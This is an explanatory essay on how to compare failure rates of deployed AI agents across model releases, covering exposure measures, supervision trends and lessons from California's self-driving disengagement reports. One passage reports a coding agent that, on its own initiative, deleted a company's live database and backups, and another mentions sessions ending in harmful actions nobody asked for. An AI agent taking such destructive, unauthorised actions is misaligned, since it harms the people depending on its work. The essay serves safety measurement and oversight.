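# Comparing the failure rates of deployed AI agents across model generations: what to divide by

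## What a failure rate is, and why releases are hard to compare

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions through tools to pursue a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent can run code, send messages or change the records in a database. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, release new models several times a year, and their customers then switch their agents to the new models. Users, insurers and regulators want to know whether agents go wrong more or less often after the switch.

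Researchers usually answer questions like this with a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the amount of opportunity to fail. Road safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven, and epidemiologists divide new cases by the time people spent at risk. There is no agreed measure to divide by for AI agents.

### Actions, turns, sessions and tasks

Suppose a developer runs a hotel booking site that charges some guests twice, and she asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent searches the code, opens four files, runs the site's tests and stops to ask whether it should also refund the guests. She says no. The agent edits two files, runs the tests again and reports that it has finished. She then finds that the receipts page no longer loads and tells the agent, which fixes it.

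Each search, edit or test run is an *action*, one call by the agent to one of its tools. A *turn* lasts from when the agent starts work until it next stops, whether it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses that definition. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from Jellyfish Research, a software vendor's research team, uses nearly the same one, ending a turn at the next human input. The developer's job took three turns, which together form a *session*, a series of turns between one user and one agent. The *task* is the piece of work itself, here the double charge, however many actions or turns it takes.

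Real sessions are somewhat longer than this one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session has about four turns, and each prompt leads to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Forty actions is therefore a fair rough estimate for an ordinary session.

Software can record every action and turn, but not where a task begins or ends. If the developer goes on to ask for a new logo, one session holds two tasks. If she gives up and starts again the next morning, one task spans two sessions. Anthropic's study uses a model to identify each session's main purpose from its transcript. This is impossible for much of the traffic on Anthropic's API, the service other companies use to build agents on Claude, because Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests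 into sessions. It analyses single actions there instead, and nobody, including Anthropic, can calculate a failure rate per task from those records.

### What counts as a failure

A *failure* is an outcome or act of the agent that the people making the comparison have defined in advance as unacceptable. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes an event that most people would call a failure. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a coding agent doing routine work in a test environment. By the founder's account, the agent encountered a credential that did not match, tried to fix the problem on its own initiative, and deleted the firm's live database and its backups with a single call to the hosting provider. The provider later recovered the data, so the event is a failure if the definition is "the agent destroys data without permission" but not if it is "the customer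 permanently loses data".

The definition of failure can affect the failure rate more than the choice of model does. In a study of coding sessions, Anthropic rated the success of each session in several ways. Among users it judged to have at least an intermediate grasp of the subject, 91–92% of sessions reached at least partial success, but only 28–33% reached "verified success", which also requires hard evidence such as passing tests. Counting only the sessions that fell short of partial success as failures gives a failure rate of 8–9%, while counting every session without verified success gives around 70%.

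### Why the count and the rate part company

*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity a system had to fail. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The *denominator* is the measure of exposure an analyst divides by, such as tasks, actions or hours.

Suppose agents on an old model attempt 1,000 tasks in a month and fail at 20. A new model comes out and people like it, so the next month agents attempt 4,000 tasks and fail at 40. Failures have doubled, but the failure rate has halved, from 2% to 1%. The ratio of the new rate to the old one is always the ratio of new to old failures divided by the ratio of new to old exposure (here, tasks attempted), which in this case is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

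Published figures often give only the numerator of that fraction. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating frontier AI, cites 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, using counts from the Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. The paper interprets the rise as a sign that companies deploy AI faster than they can assure its safety. That may be right, but the counts alone do not establish it. They rose 2.4-fold, and if use of AI grew by more than that, incidents per use fell.

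In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of deaths per vehicle mile. They built an index of incidents from news reports, lawsuits and company disclosures, and an index of usage from active users, messages, computing volume and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell to about a fifth of its starting value. Removing any single data series left the ratio between 0.11 and 0.31 of its starting value, so the decline looks fairly solid.

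The size of the drop is less reliable. The comparison rests on three yearly data points, consumer chatbots dominate the usage index, and the authors call the validity of the incident index weak. The lead author also works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in whether people consider these systems insurable.

Reporting adds a further complication. A failure enters a public count only if somebody notices it and reports it, so what a reader sees is roughly

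reported failures = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported.

Mengesha and colleagues start their method from this separation because a rise in the count can come from any of the three terms. For example, a company that gets better at catching violations will report more of them. Trout and colleagues suspect that better detection affected one of their own comparisons. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio hardly changed.

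Few fields have good denominators. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses California's records of autonomous miles as the exposure measure for self-driving cars. For deepfakes, it falls back on the number of stars that programmers have given to open-source deepfake tools on GitHub.

### How a new model changes exposure

The arrival of a new model can move exposure in three ways.

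The most obvious reason the number of failures can rise is that people use the agent more. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If the new users worked as the existing ones did, the number of failures would double over the same weeks even if the agent had not changed.

People also give newer models longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that persistence gives a long-running model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A task of 400 actions has ten times as many chances to go wrong as a task of 40, but a per-task failure rate counts each as one task.

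A newer release may also be given riskier or less supervised work. An agent that edits a draft and one that edits a live payment system may take the same number of actions in the same time, but a wrong action in the payment system can do much more harm. A person who approves each command will stop some of the bad ones, and Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve everything automatically more often than newcomers do. Anthropic describes *autonomy*, the degree to which an agent acts without a person directing or approving what it does, as a feature of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product together. Counts of tasks, actions or hours do not reflect changes in autonomy.

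An analyst cannot wait for these shifts to settle, because the model itself causes some of them. People tend to give a better model harder work, much as the best surgeons get the sickest patients, so its record can look worse.

### Three questions

People who ask whether a new model is safer may be asking any of three questions. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that an evaluator should choose the claim before looking for suitable data, because logs and incident reports are collected for other purposes and are easy to misuse as evidence.

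*How much harm do agents cause in total?* This matters to a regulator, or to an insurer adding up its possible losses. They need a count, preferably weighted by severity, because dividing by use would hide the total. The count has to be reasonably complete, and public ones are not. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues agent failures from public disclosures, warns that none of its counts estimates how common failures are or how risky a given vendor is. The largest block of its records comes from one independent research site, and a whole malware campaign gets a single entry however many victims it had.

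A user who wants to know how likely a task she hands over is to go wrong needs a failure rate per task, ideally for tasks like her own.

Developers deciding whether to release a model, and customers deciding whether to switch to it, want to know whether it fails less than the old one on the same work. Answering that takes a matched comparison, in which both models face the same work under the same conditions. For example, *Claw-Eval* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, ran three newer models on the same tasks, three times each, under the same protocol, and compared each with its predecessor.

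*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) comes closer to real use by running a new model on conversations that users had with an earlier one. It uses the results to forecast how common each kind of misbehaviour will be after release, and compares these forecasts with the assumption that the old rate will continue. Where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories. Where the rate changed less, it was more accurate in only 3 of 9. The method seems most useful when the new model behaves differently from the old one.

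Invented numbers show how far apart the answers to these questions can lie. Take 1,000 tasks on each model:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 9 failures in 900 (1%) | 4 failures in 500 (0.8%) |
| Long tasks | 10 failures in 100 (10%) | 40 failures in 500 (8%) |
| All tasks | 19 failures in 1,000 (1.9%) | 44 failures in 1,000 (4.4%) |

The new model fails a fifth less often than the old one on both short and long tasks. Yet total failures and the overall failure rate have both more than doubled, because people now hand over five times as many long tasks. A customer who compares the overall rates, 4.4% for the new model and 1.9% for the old, and stays with the old model has drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate figures. So has a regulator who expects fewer accidents because the new model fails less on every kind of task. Someone with a short task faces a 0.8% risk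 of failure with the new model, and neither overall rate would help her much.

Mengesha and colleagues found that total harm rose while harm per use fell, though they studied chatbots, not agents. They estimated that US users' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number containing a reply that encouraged it or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share with such a reply fell from 60% to about a third.

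These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's test results for its own models to every chatbot on the market. With uncertainty included, the estimated probability that exposure rose while harm per use fell is only 59%. Even so, the case shows why a company that reports a safer product and a critic who reports more victims may both be right.

The closest precedent for this kind of dispute is the one over self-driving cars. They also took over work from people, their makers held the most complete logs, and outsiders argued for a decade over the public figures. The argument began with disengagements, the moments when a self-driving system switched off during testing. Lin and colleagues note that California collected disengagement reports as a record of each company's own testing and never intended them for ranking companies against each other.

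## How the work given to agents has changed

Published evidence only partly supports the claim that users give newer models longer and riskier work. The longest pieces of work have grown longer, mostly among a minority of heavy users, and experienced users supervise agents differently from newcomers. The only published measurement of risk is from early 2026, so there is nothing to compare it with.

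### Two views of agent use

The fullest evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which uses two sources. The first is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, time each turn and see when people step in, but this is a single product used overwhelmingly for software. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, which covers thousands of customers' agents but shows each action in isolation.

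Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to long jobs, because an agent that edits 200 files has 200 chances to enter the sample, while one that sends a single email has one. Because privacy rules keep Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying records, Claude estimated how complex or risky each action was and whether a person was involved. Anthropic checked those estimates against internal data where it could.

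### The longest turns got longer

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the months before the study. Nearly every percentile below the 99th also held steady. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The growth in the longest turns adds little to the total time agents spend working. Half of all turns last 45 seconds or more, so in any 1,000 turns, those 500 take more than six hours in total. Making the longest turn 20 minutes longer adds about 5% to that time. The growth matters more for rare, serious failures, which can go unnoticed for longer during a long unattended run.

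Data from outside Anthropic show a similar difference between ordinary turns and the longest ones, but not the same steady growth. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions from open-source developers, the median turn length is stable, while the length of the longest turns fluctuates. The 99.9th percentile over the whole period is 55 minutes.

Running time is also only a rough measure of how much work an agent did. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, as does an agent that hands parts of it to several subagents at once. Waiting lengthens a run without adding work. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another that woke every ten minutes to check on something and produced no output.

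### Did new models cause the growth?

Anthropic points out that turn length rose smoothly across model releases. If better models were the only cause, it should have jumped with each launch. Anthropic suggests instead that heavy users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work, while the product kept improving. It also argues that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, turns could lengthen without a new model.

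A new model could cause much of the growth and still produce a smooth curve, because users do not all switch on release day and need time to learn what the model can do. Anthropic also plots a seven-day average, which smooths out any jump.

After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter. Anthropic hypothesizes that this happened because the user base was doubling and people were returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. User growth can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if no existing user changes anything. Suppose users run a million turns a week, and 1,000 of them last longer than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. New users then add another million turns a week, all of them short. The 1,000 turns over 45 minutes are now one in 2,000, and the 99.9th percentile drops to the length of the 2,000th longest turn.

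The newsletter Latent Space noticed in the same chart that turn length recovered when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. This recovery fits a model effect better than the earlier smooth rise does, but a single rebound that coincides with a release doesn't prove that the new model caused it.

Jellyfish's records are more useful here because they separate the models. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile held at around 70 to 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, the figure started lower in mid-March, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish concludes that new models increase how long agents can run, yet the settled figure is within the old model's range. The spike may be due as much to who tries a new model first, and what they use it for, as to the model itself. Either way, anyone comparing the two models' failures during those first weeks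 would have measured Opus 4.7 on unusually long work.

Timing alone therefore cannot show how much of a shift the model caused. Measuring that would take a comparison of similar users working with different models in the same weeks, ideally with the models assigned at random.

### Larger jobs and a different mix

Turn length measures how long the agent took. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the request instead. They all worked for OpenAI as staff or paid contractors, and they studied its agent, Codex. They used a model to estimate, from a sample of users' prompts, how long an experienced person would need to do each job without AI.

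| Individual users who sent at least one prompt worth | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour or more of human work | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| 8 hours or more of human work | 2.1% | 25.6% |

These shares count users, not prompts, so they exaggerate the change in the work. Someone who sends more prompts is more likely to send at least one big one, even if the typical prompt stays the same. If every prompt has the same chance *p* of being a full-day job, a user who sends *n* prompts has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of sending at least one such job.

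On that assumption, users would have had to send about 14 times as many prompts for extra use alone to raise the full-day figure from 2.1% to 25.6%, but less than three times as many to explain the rise in the one-hour figure. No single increase in prompts fits both, so the tasks in those prompts probably got bigger. Real users differ from one another, so this is only a rough check. The sample is also narrow, covering 0.1% of individual accounts, all belonging to people who let OpenAI train on their data.

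Even if the requests did grow, better models may not be the cause. Johnston and colleagues mention both better models and more practised users and do not separate the two. The user base also changed. Weekly active users of Codex increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. By June, according to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026), knowledge workers made up about 20% of users and were adopting Codex more than three times as fast as developers.

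As with Claude Code, the heaviest Codex users run it far more than the typical user. Outside OpenAI, the median user still ran Codex only intermittently through the day. At the 99th percentile, daily running time grew by about 25% among business users and 50% among individuals over the period studied. Within OpenAI, staff at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent turns a day by running several agents at once.

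The size of a request also depends on where it comes in the session. The first turn in a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour, since people tend to start with the big request and follow it with small corrections. A failure rate per turn therefore depends partly on how many corrections people make.

The kind of work has also changed. Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code sessions found that fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Over the same period, operating software, which includes deploying it and monitoring live systems, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20%.

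Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. These estimates are coarse and don't measure risk. The shift towards operating software may have made mistakes more serious, because that work often involves acting on live systems, but Anthropic did not measure this.

Some apparent changes in the mix come from the same work moving between products. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coding was migrating from the Claude.ai chat service to the API, where Claude Code accounts for a large share of the traffic sampled. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* reports that since August 2025 the share of computing and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% in the API and fallen by 18% in Claude.ai. An analyst with only the API records would see agents taking on more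 coding, but some of that coding would be work that people used to do in the chat window.

Some evidence of longer work comes from outside these two companies. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. Programming prompts were longer than others and were lengthening faster. However, prompt length measures how much text the model received, and is weak evidence of how long it then worked.

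### How closely people watch

At the time of Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch this off and let every action through. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking every step to intervening when something looks wrong.

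Anthropic plots these figures by users' experience, not by model or date. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. The curve does not show that a typical user will loosen the controls at the same pace, or that a new model prompts anyone to do so.

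People tend to supervise long and complex work less closely. On the public API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. In Jellyfish's records, a person was active for 30% of the time or less in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length, and in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns. Part of that difference is arithmetic, because a few minutes of human attention make up a small fraction of a long turn. Still, when people give a model longer jobs, they will often supervise it less closely.

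An agent can also limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of such stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A new model that asks fewer questions would therefore work more autonomously even if its users changed nothing.

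Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per internal session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is the best sign that people can supervise less and still get better results, but Anthropic's employees know the product unusually well, and people step in for reasons other than failure. OpenAI's researchers were further from hands-off use. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, their agents were succeeding more often on long jobs than at the start of 2026, but more than half of the jobs that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

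Overall, the way people and agents work together may have changed less. *SWE-chat* reports that, across its sessions dated January to September 2026, the shares of turns in which the agent stopped itself, the user interrupted or the user pushed back all stayed fairly stable. These averages can hide changes in individual users, because a steady flow of cautious newcomers offsets the people who are growing less cautious.

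Supervision can also change overnight without a new model. On 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began to run in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In this mode a separate classifier, instead of the user, reviews each action and blocks those it judges destructive or outside the user's environment. Anthropic's reason was that manual approval had become a formality. Developers approved 97% of the prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026).

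In a controlled study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. If those rates held in real use, switching from manual approval to auto mode would cut the share of dangerous commands that got through from 86.4% to 11%, nearly eightfold, with the same model issuing the same commands. The gap in practice is probably smaller. Among flagged real sessions, Anthropic found that those with manual approval were a little more than twice as likely as those in auto mode to end in harmful actions the user had not asked for. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

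Anyone who compares Claude Code's failures in July and September 2026 has to account for this change before crediting a model with any improvement. The date of the change also differs between customers, because the feature was still optional for Enterprise and API customers in mid-August, and Anthropic planned to make it their default over the following month.

### Risk has been measured once

In its February study, Anthropic had Claude score the risk of each of 998,481 API calls from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Claude scored autonomy on a similar scale. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

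Most groups were at the low end for risk. Actions that planted hidden code to steal access keys had the highest average shown, 6.0. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8, retrieving patients' medical records 4.4 and deploying fixes to live web applications 3.6. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest actions were security tests, and it cannot tell a simulated financial trade from a real one.

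Claude classified 80% of calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as having a person involved in some way. The second figure is probably too high, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer.

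Although that last figure is small, irreversible actions can still affect a sizeable share of sessions. If they were spread evenly, a session of 40 actions would have about a 27% chance of containing at least one. That estimate is rough, because irreversible actions are surely not spread evenly and the API sample covers many agents unlike Claude Code.

Anthropic's sample covers one period, from late 2025 to early 2026. Anthropic said it could repeat the exercise to see whether use was moving towards riskier tasks, but its June study measured the value of the work and left out risk. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trend in how risky agents' actions are, so the claim that newer models receive riskier work may be true but has no such trend to support it.

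The nearest substitute for a record of agents' work is a record of the tools people obtain for them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, catalogued 177,436 tools that developers had published through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Some tools change something, such as a file or a bank balance, while the rest only read information or help the agent reason. Tools that change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%.

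Stein's findings are good evidence that agents can do more than before, but much weaker evidence that they do riskier things. Stein counts installations rather than uses, and could match only 3,854 of 19,388 tool packages to download figures. Stein also counts editing a file as changing something, and most of these tools support medium-stakes work. Stein states that the study does not measure risk directly.

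In the study, the number of packages that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of public agent tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold, so payment tools are probably not a larger share of what agents can use than they were before.

A second round of Anthropic's risk scores would be more informative, as long as the same version of Claude did the scoring with the same instructions. Otherwise the average could rise or fall because the scoring method had changed.

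## Deciding what counts as a failure: the self-driving disengagement dispute

An analyst who has miscounted the failures cannot repair the mistake by choosing a better denominator. Suppose a company records half of its old model's failures and all of its new model's. The new model will look twice as bad as it should per task, per action and per hour, because the error is in the numerator each time:

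measured ratio of new rate to old = true ratio × (share of new model's failures recorded ÷ share of old model's failures recorded).

Exposure does not appear in the last factor, so changing the measure of exposure cannot correct an error there. California's attempt to count the failures of self-driving cars had this kind of error.

### What companies had to report

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing self-driving cars on public roads. Test cars usually carry a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary. Under rules dating from 2014, each permit holder had to report its disengagements once a year.

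The California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch-off of the self-driving mode either because a failure of the technology was detected or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For cars with nobody at the wheel, the second condition was that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required the switch-off.

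For each disengagement, companies had to give the type of road, the conditions, a plain-language account of the cause, and who or what had initiated it: the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. They also had to report how many miles each car had driven itself each month. Anyone could therefore divide one number by the other, and journalists did so every year. These are some of the results for 2019, from Claims Journal and The Verge Today's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*:

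| Company | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.076 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 0.082 | 12,221 |
| Zoox | about 0.6 | about 1,700 |
| Apple | about 8.5 | about 118 |
| Aurora | 10.6 | about 94 |

As a ranking, this puts Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, just ahead of Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary. Aurora, whose chief executive had once run Google's self-driving team, comes last, with a rate about 140 times Waymo's.

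The rates in the table are based on small numbers of disengagements. Waymo's rate works out to about 110 in 1.45 million miles, and Cruise's to about 68 in 831,040. Nine more disengagements that year would have made Waymo's rate equal to Cruise's, and slightly more cautious instructions to Waymo's safety drivers could have produced them. Aurora's rate comes from only 13,429 miles.

### Why the count misled

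Companies did not all count the same events. Bigelow (2018), in *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, pointed out that the definition left some latitude, so one company might report an event that another left out. This is partly because of the word "requires" in the second branch, which leaves the company to judge whether a takeover was necessary.

Apple reported every type of disengagement for the first half of 2018, including ordinary software warnings, and then switched to tracking only significant ones, according to *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, a blog post on the 2018 filings. Its average rose from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019. Apple's cars may have improved, but some of that gain probably came from the new way of counting.

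The written explanations did little to help. The law firm Fenwick (2020) found that the most common cause given was a "perception discrepancy", a term with no settled meaning that could cover anything from a precaution to an extremely hazardous malfunction. Toyota's research arm described almost all of its disengagements as proactive interventions by the safety driver, which could mean nearly anything.

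Cautious safety drivers also raised the disengagement rate. Companies train them to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so many takeovers prevent no accident. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, said that his drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. A company that told its drivers to take over early would report a worse rate than one that told them to wait, even though its testing was safer. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, said that drivers who know people are watching the rate may hesitate to switch the system on in an awkward spot, which removes difficult miles from the record.

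Testing on easy routes lowered the disengagement rate. Cruise drove more than 125,000 of its 131,676 test miles in 2017 in San Francisco, where drivers have to intervene more often than on a quiet highway. Bosch reported 598 disengagements in 1,454 miles that year, about one every two and a half miles, because it was using its three cars to test unusual situations. In the same period, analysts at Navigant Research ranked Bosch and its partner Daimler third in the race to bring self-driving cars to market.

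Besides being bad for comparing companies, the reports may be unreliable for following one company over time, which is closer to comparing two generations of a model. Apple changed its method, and Fenwick reported that some companies accused their rivals of choosing easier miles each year to show progress. Over the reporting year that ended in November 2017, Cruise went from one disengagement every 395 miles to one every 5,224. Its cars may well have become much better, but the filings are not enough to separate that improvement from changes in how its drivers behaved or which streets they used.

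Disengagements also don't measure harm directly, since someone can drive into the back of a self-driving car without giving its safety driver a reason to take over. In September and October 2017, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements. Crash counts have problems too, but they at least record something that happened to the car.

Finally, the reports left out much of the driving. They covered tests, including tests without a safety driver, but not the commercial services that companies ran under deployment permits once their cars were good enough to carry paying passengers. The miles reported to the DMV fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) attributes the drop to Waymo's probable shift from testing to deployment.

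Even when companies reported driverless tests, their disengagement counts were not comparable with those from cars with an alert driver. Cruise reported no disengagements in 6,400 miles without a safety driver, according to *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*. With nobody at the wheel, a disengagement could happen only if a remote centre ordered the car to stop or the software detected a failure.

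### The case for the reports

The companies' complaints were partly self-interested. In February 2019, when its rate had just improved, Waymo (2019) wrote that a lower rate showed its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. A year later it said on Twitter that the metric gave no relevant insight into its technology. Jim McPherson, a lawyer specialising in self-driving cars, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid but others came across as disingenuous, because companies could have explained each disengagement more fully.

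The best argument for the reports was that the public had nothing else. Claims Journal called them the only standardized measure of the technology available to the U.S. public, and noted that Arizona and Florida had attracted testing partly because they required no disclosure. Bigelow listed the reports' defects but called the numbers perhaps the best available. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, described crash and disengagement reports as a window into the state of the technology. GM Authority's *GM Cruise Co-Founder and CTO Kyle Vogt Says Its Time for New* (2020) quotes Vogt himself calling the data "really great for giving the public a sense of what's happening".

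Disengagement reports are worth publishing, but they are a poor basis for ranking companies. A log of what went wrong and where can be useful to a regulator even if the total number of disengagements means little. The DMV warned against such rankings but published disengagements and miles side by side, which made companies easy to rank.

### What replaced disengagements

The DMV's draft rules of April 2025 would have required monthly disengagement reports alongside several new reports, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load if New DMV Law*. Companies collectively opposed this, arguing that disengagements had the weakest link to safety of all the proposed measures, because drivers often switch the system off for routine reasons. The DMV agreed and dropped the requirement from its revised draft in December.

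The California DMV announced the final rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". After more than ten years of collecting these reports, the DMV described the old rule in the same document as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, although the regulation had covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety.

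Companies now report four main things in place of disengagements, along with crashes and police notices of traffic violations:

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failures | In tests with a safety driver, the driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilizations | A car with no driver gets stuck and cannot continue |
| Hard braking | The car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more |
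| Miles travelled | Miles driven in autonomous mode, in testing and in commercial service |

The last row closes the largest gap in the old data by including commercial miles. The first row is the direct successor to the disengagement, and companies asked for it by name. Its full name is "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", and California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. A driver who takes over out of politeness or nerves no longer adds to the count.

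The new definition removes noise but gives the reporting company more discretion. Suppose a car misjudges a cyclist's speed and the safety driver grabs the wheel. Under the old rule this was plainly a disengagement, since safe operation required the driver to act. Under the new one it counts only if the misjudgement was a malfunction, and a company could argue that every component had worked as designed. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, raised a similar worry in *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025). It did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagements, but it called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than the old one.

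Software can apply hard-braking thresholds to every mile without relying on anyone's opinion, but the result is hard to interpret, since a sudden stop may reflect excellent driving or earlier carelessness. The thresholds also leave out many events. The agency pointed out that, apart from freeways, San Francisco has virtually no roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, so the city with the most self-driving traffic in the state would probably report almost no braking events. Cars can still kill pedestrians below that speed.

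Companies had 120 days after the rules took effect to begin most of this reporting. There is not yet a full year of the new figures, so it is too early to know whether they are more consistent than the old ones.

### Interruptions and refusals of agents

Users of AI agents can also take over, by interrupting an agent in the middle of a turn or refusing when it asks for permission to run a command. Software logs both events automatically, so they are the obvious things to count in a failure rate, just as disengagements were.

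Counts of user interruptions and refusals have the same defects as disengagement counts. Some interruptions stop a disaster, while others happen because the user changed her mind or wanted to add a detail. A user's refusal, like a driver's takeover, is a reaction to what the system did, and it depends on how closely the person was watching. Many failures produce no reaction at all, as when Anthropic's paid testers let through most of the dangerous commands.

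An invented example shows why a falling intervention rate is hard to interpret. Each column covers 1,000 turns with an agent. In the second column, a new model makes far fewer harmful attempts, and users watch it as closely as they watched the old one. In the third, the new model is no better than the old one, but users watch it less closely.

| | Old model | Better model, same watching | Same quality, less watching |
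|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts attempted | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Share that users stop | 75% | 75% | 30% |
| Harmful acts stopped | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Harmless acts stopped | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| **Interventions logged** | **40** | **16** | **16** |
| Harmful acts that get through | 10 | 2 | 28 |

Both new models cut logged interventions by 60%. Compared with the old model, a fifth as many harmful acts get through with one and nearly three times as many with the other. A developer with only the intervention log cannot tell which one was released.

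Harder work can make a good model look worse here too, because users may watch the agent more closely during such work and interrupt it more. Something similar may explain why experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than newcomers.

An agent running unattended, like a test car with no one inside, has no one present to step in. Users can't refuse a command that the agent never submits for approval, so a product that stops requesting approval will record no more refusals. If a classifier takes over approvals, its blocks are a different kind of event and shouldn't be added to users' earlier refusals. California's forms at least recorded who initiated each disengagement. Agent logs should likewise separate user interruptions, the agent's own stops to ask a question, and blocks by automatic safeguards.

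Intervention figures are a poor measure of how often an agent fails, but they are still worth collecting because they show how much attention people have to give it, which matters to anyone paying for that attention.

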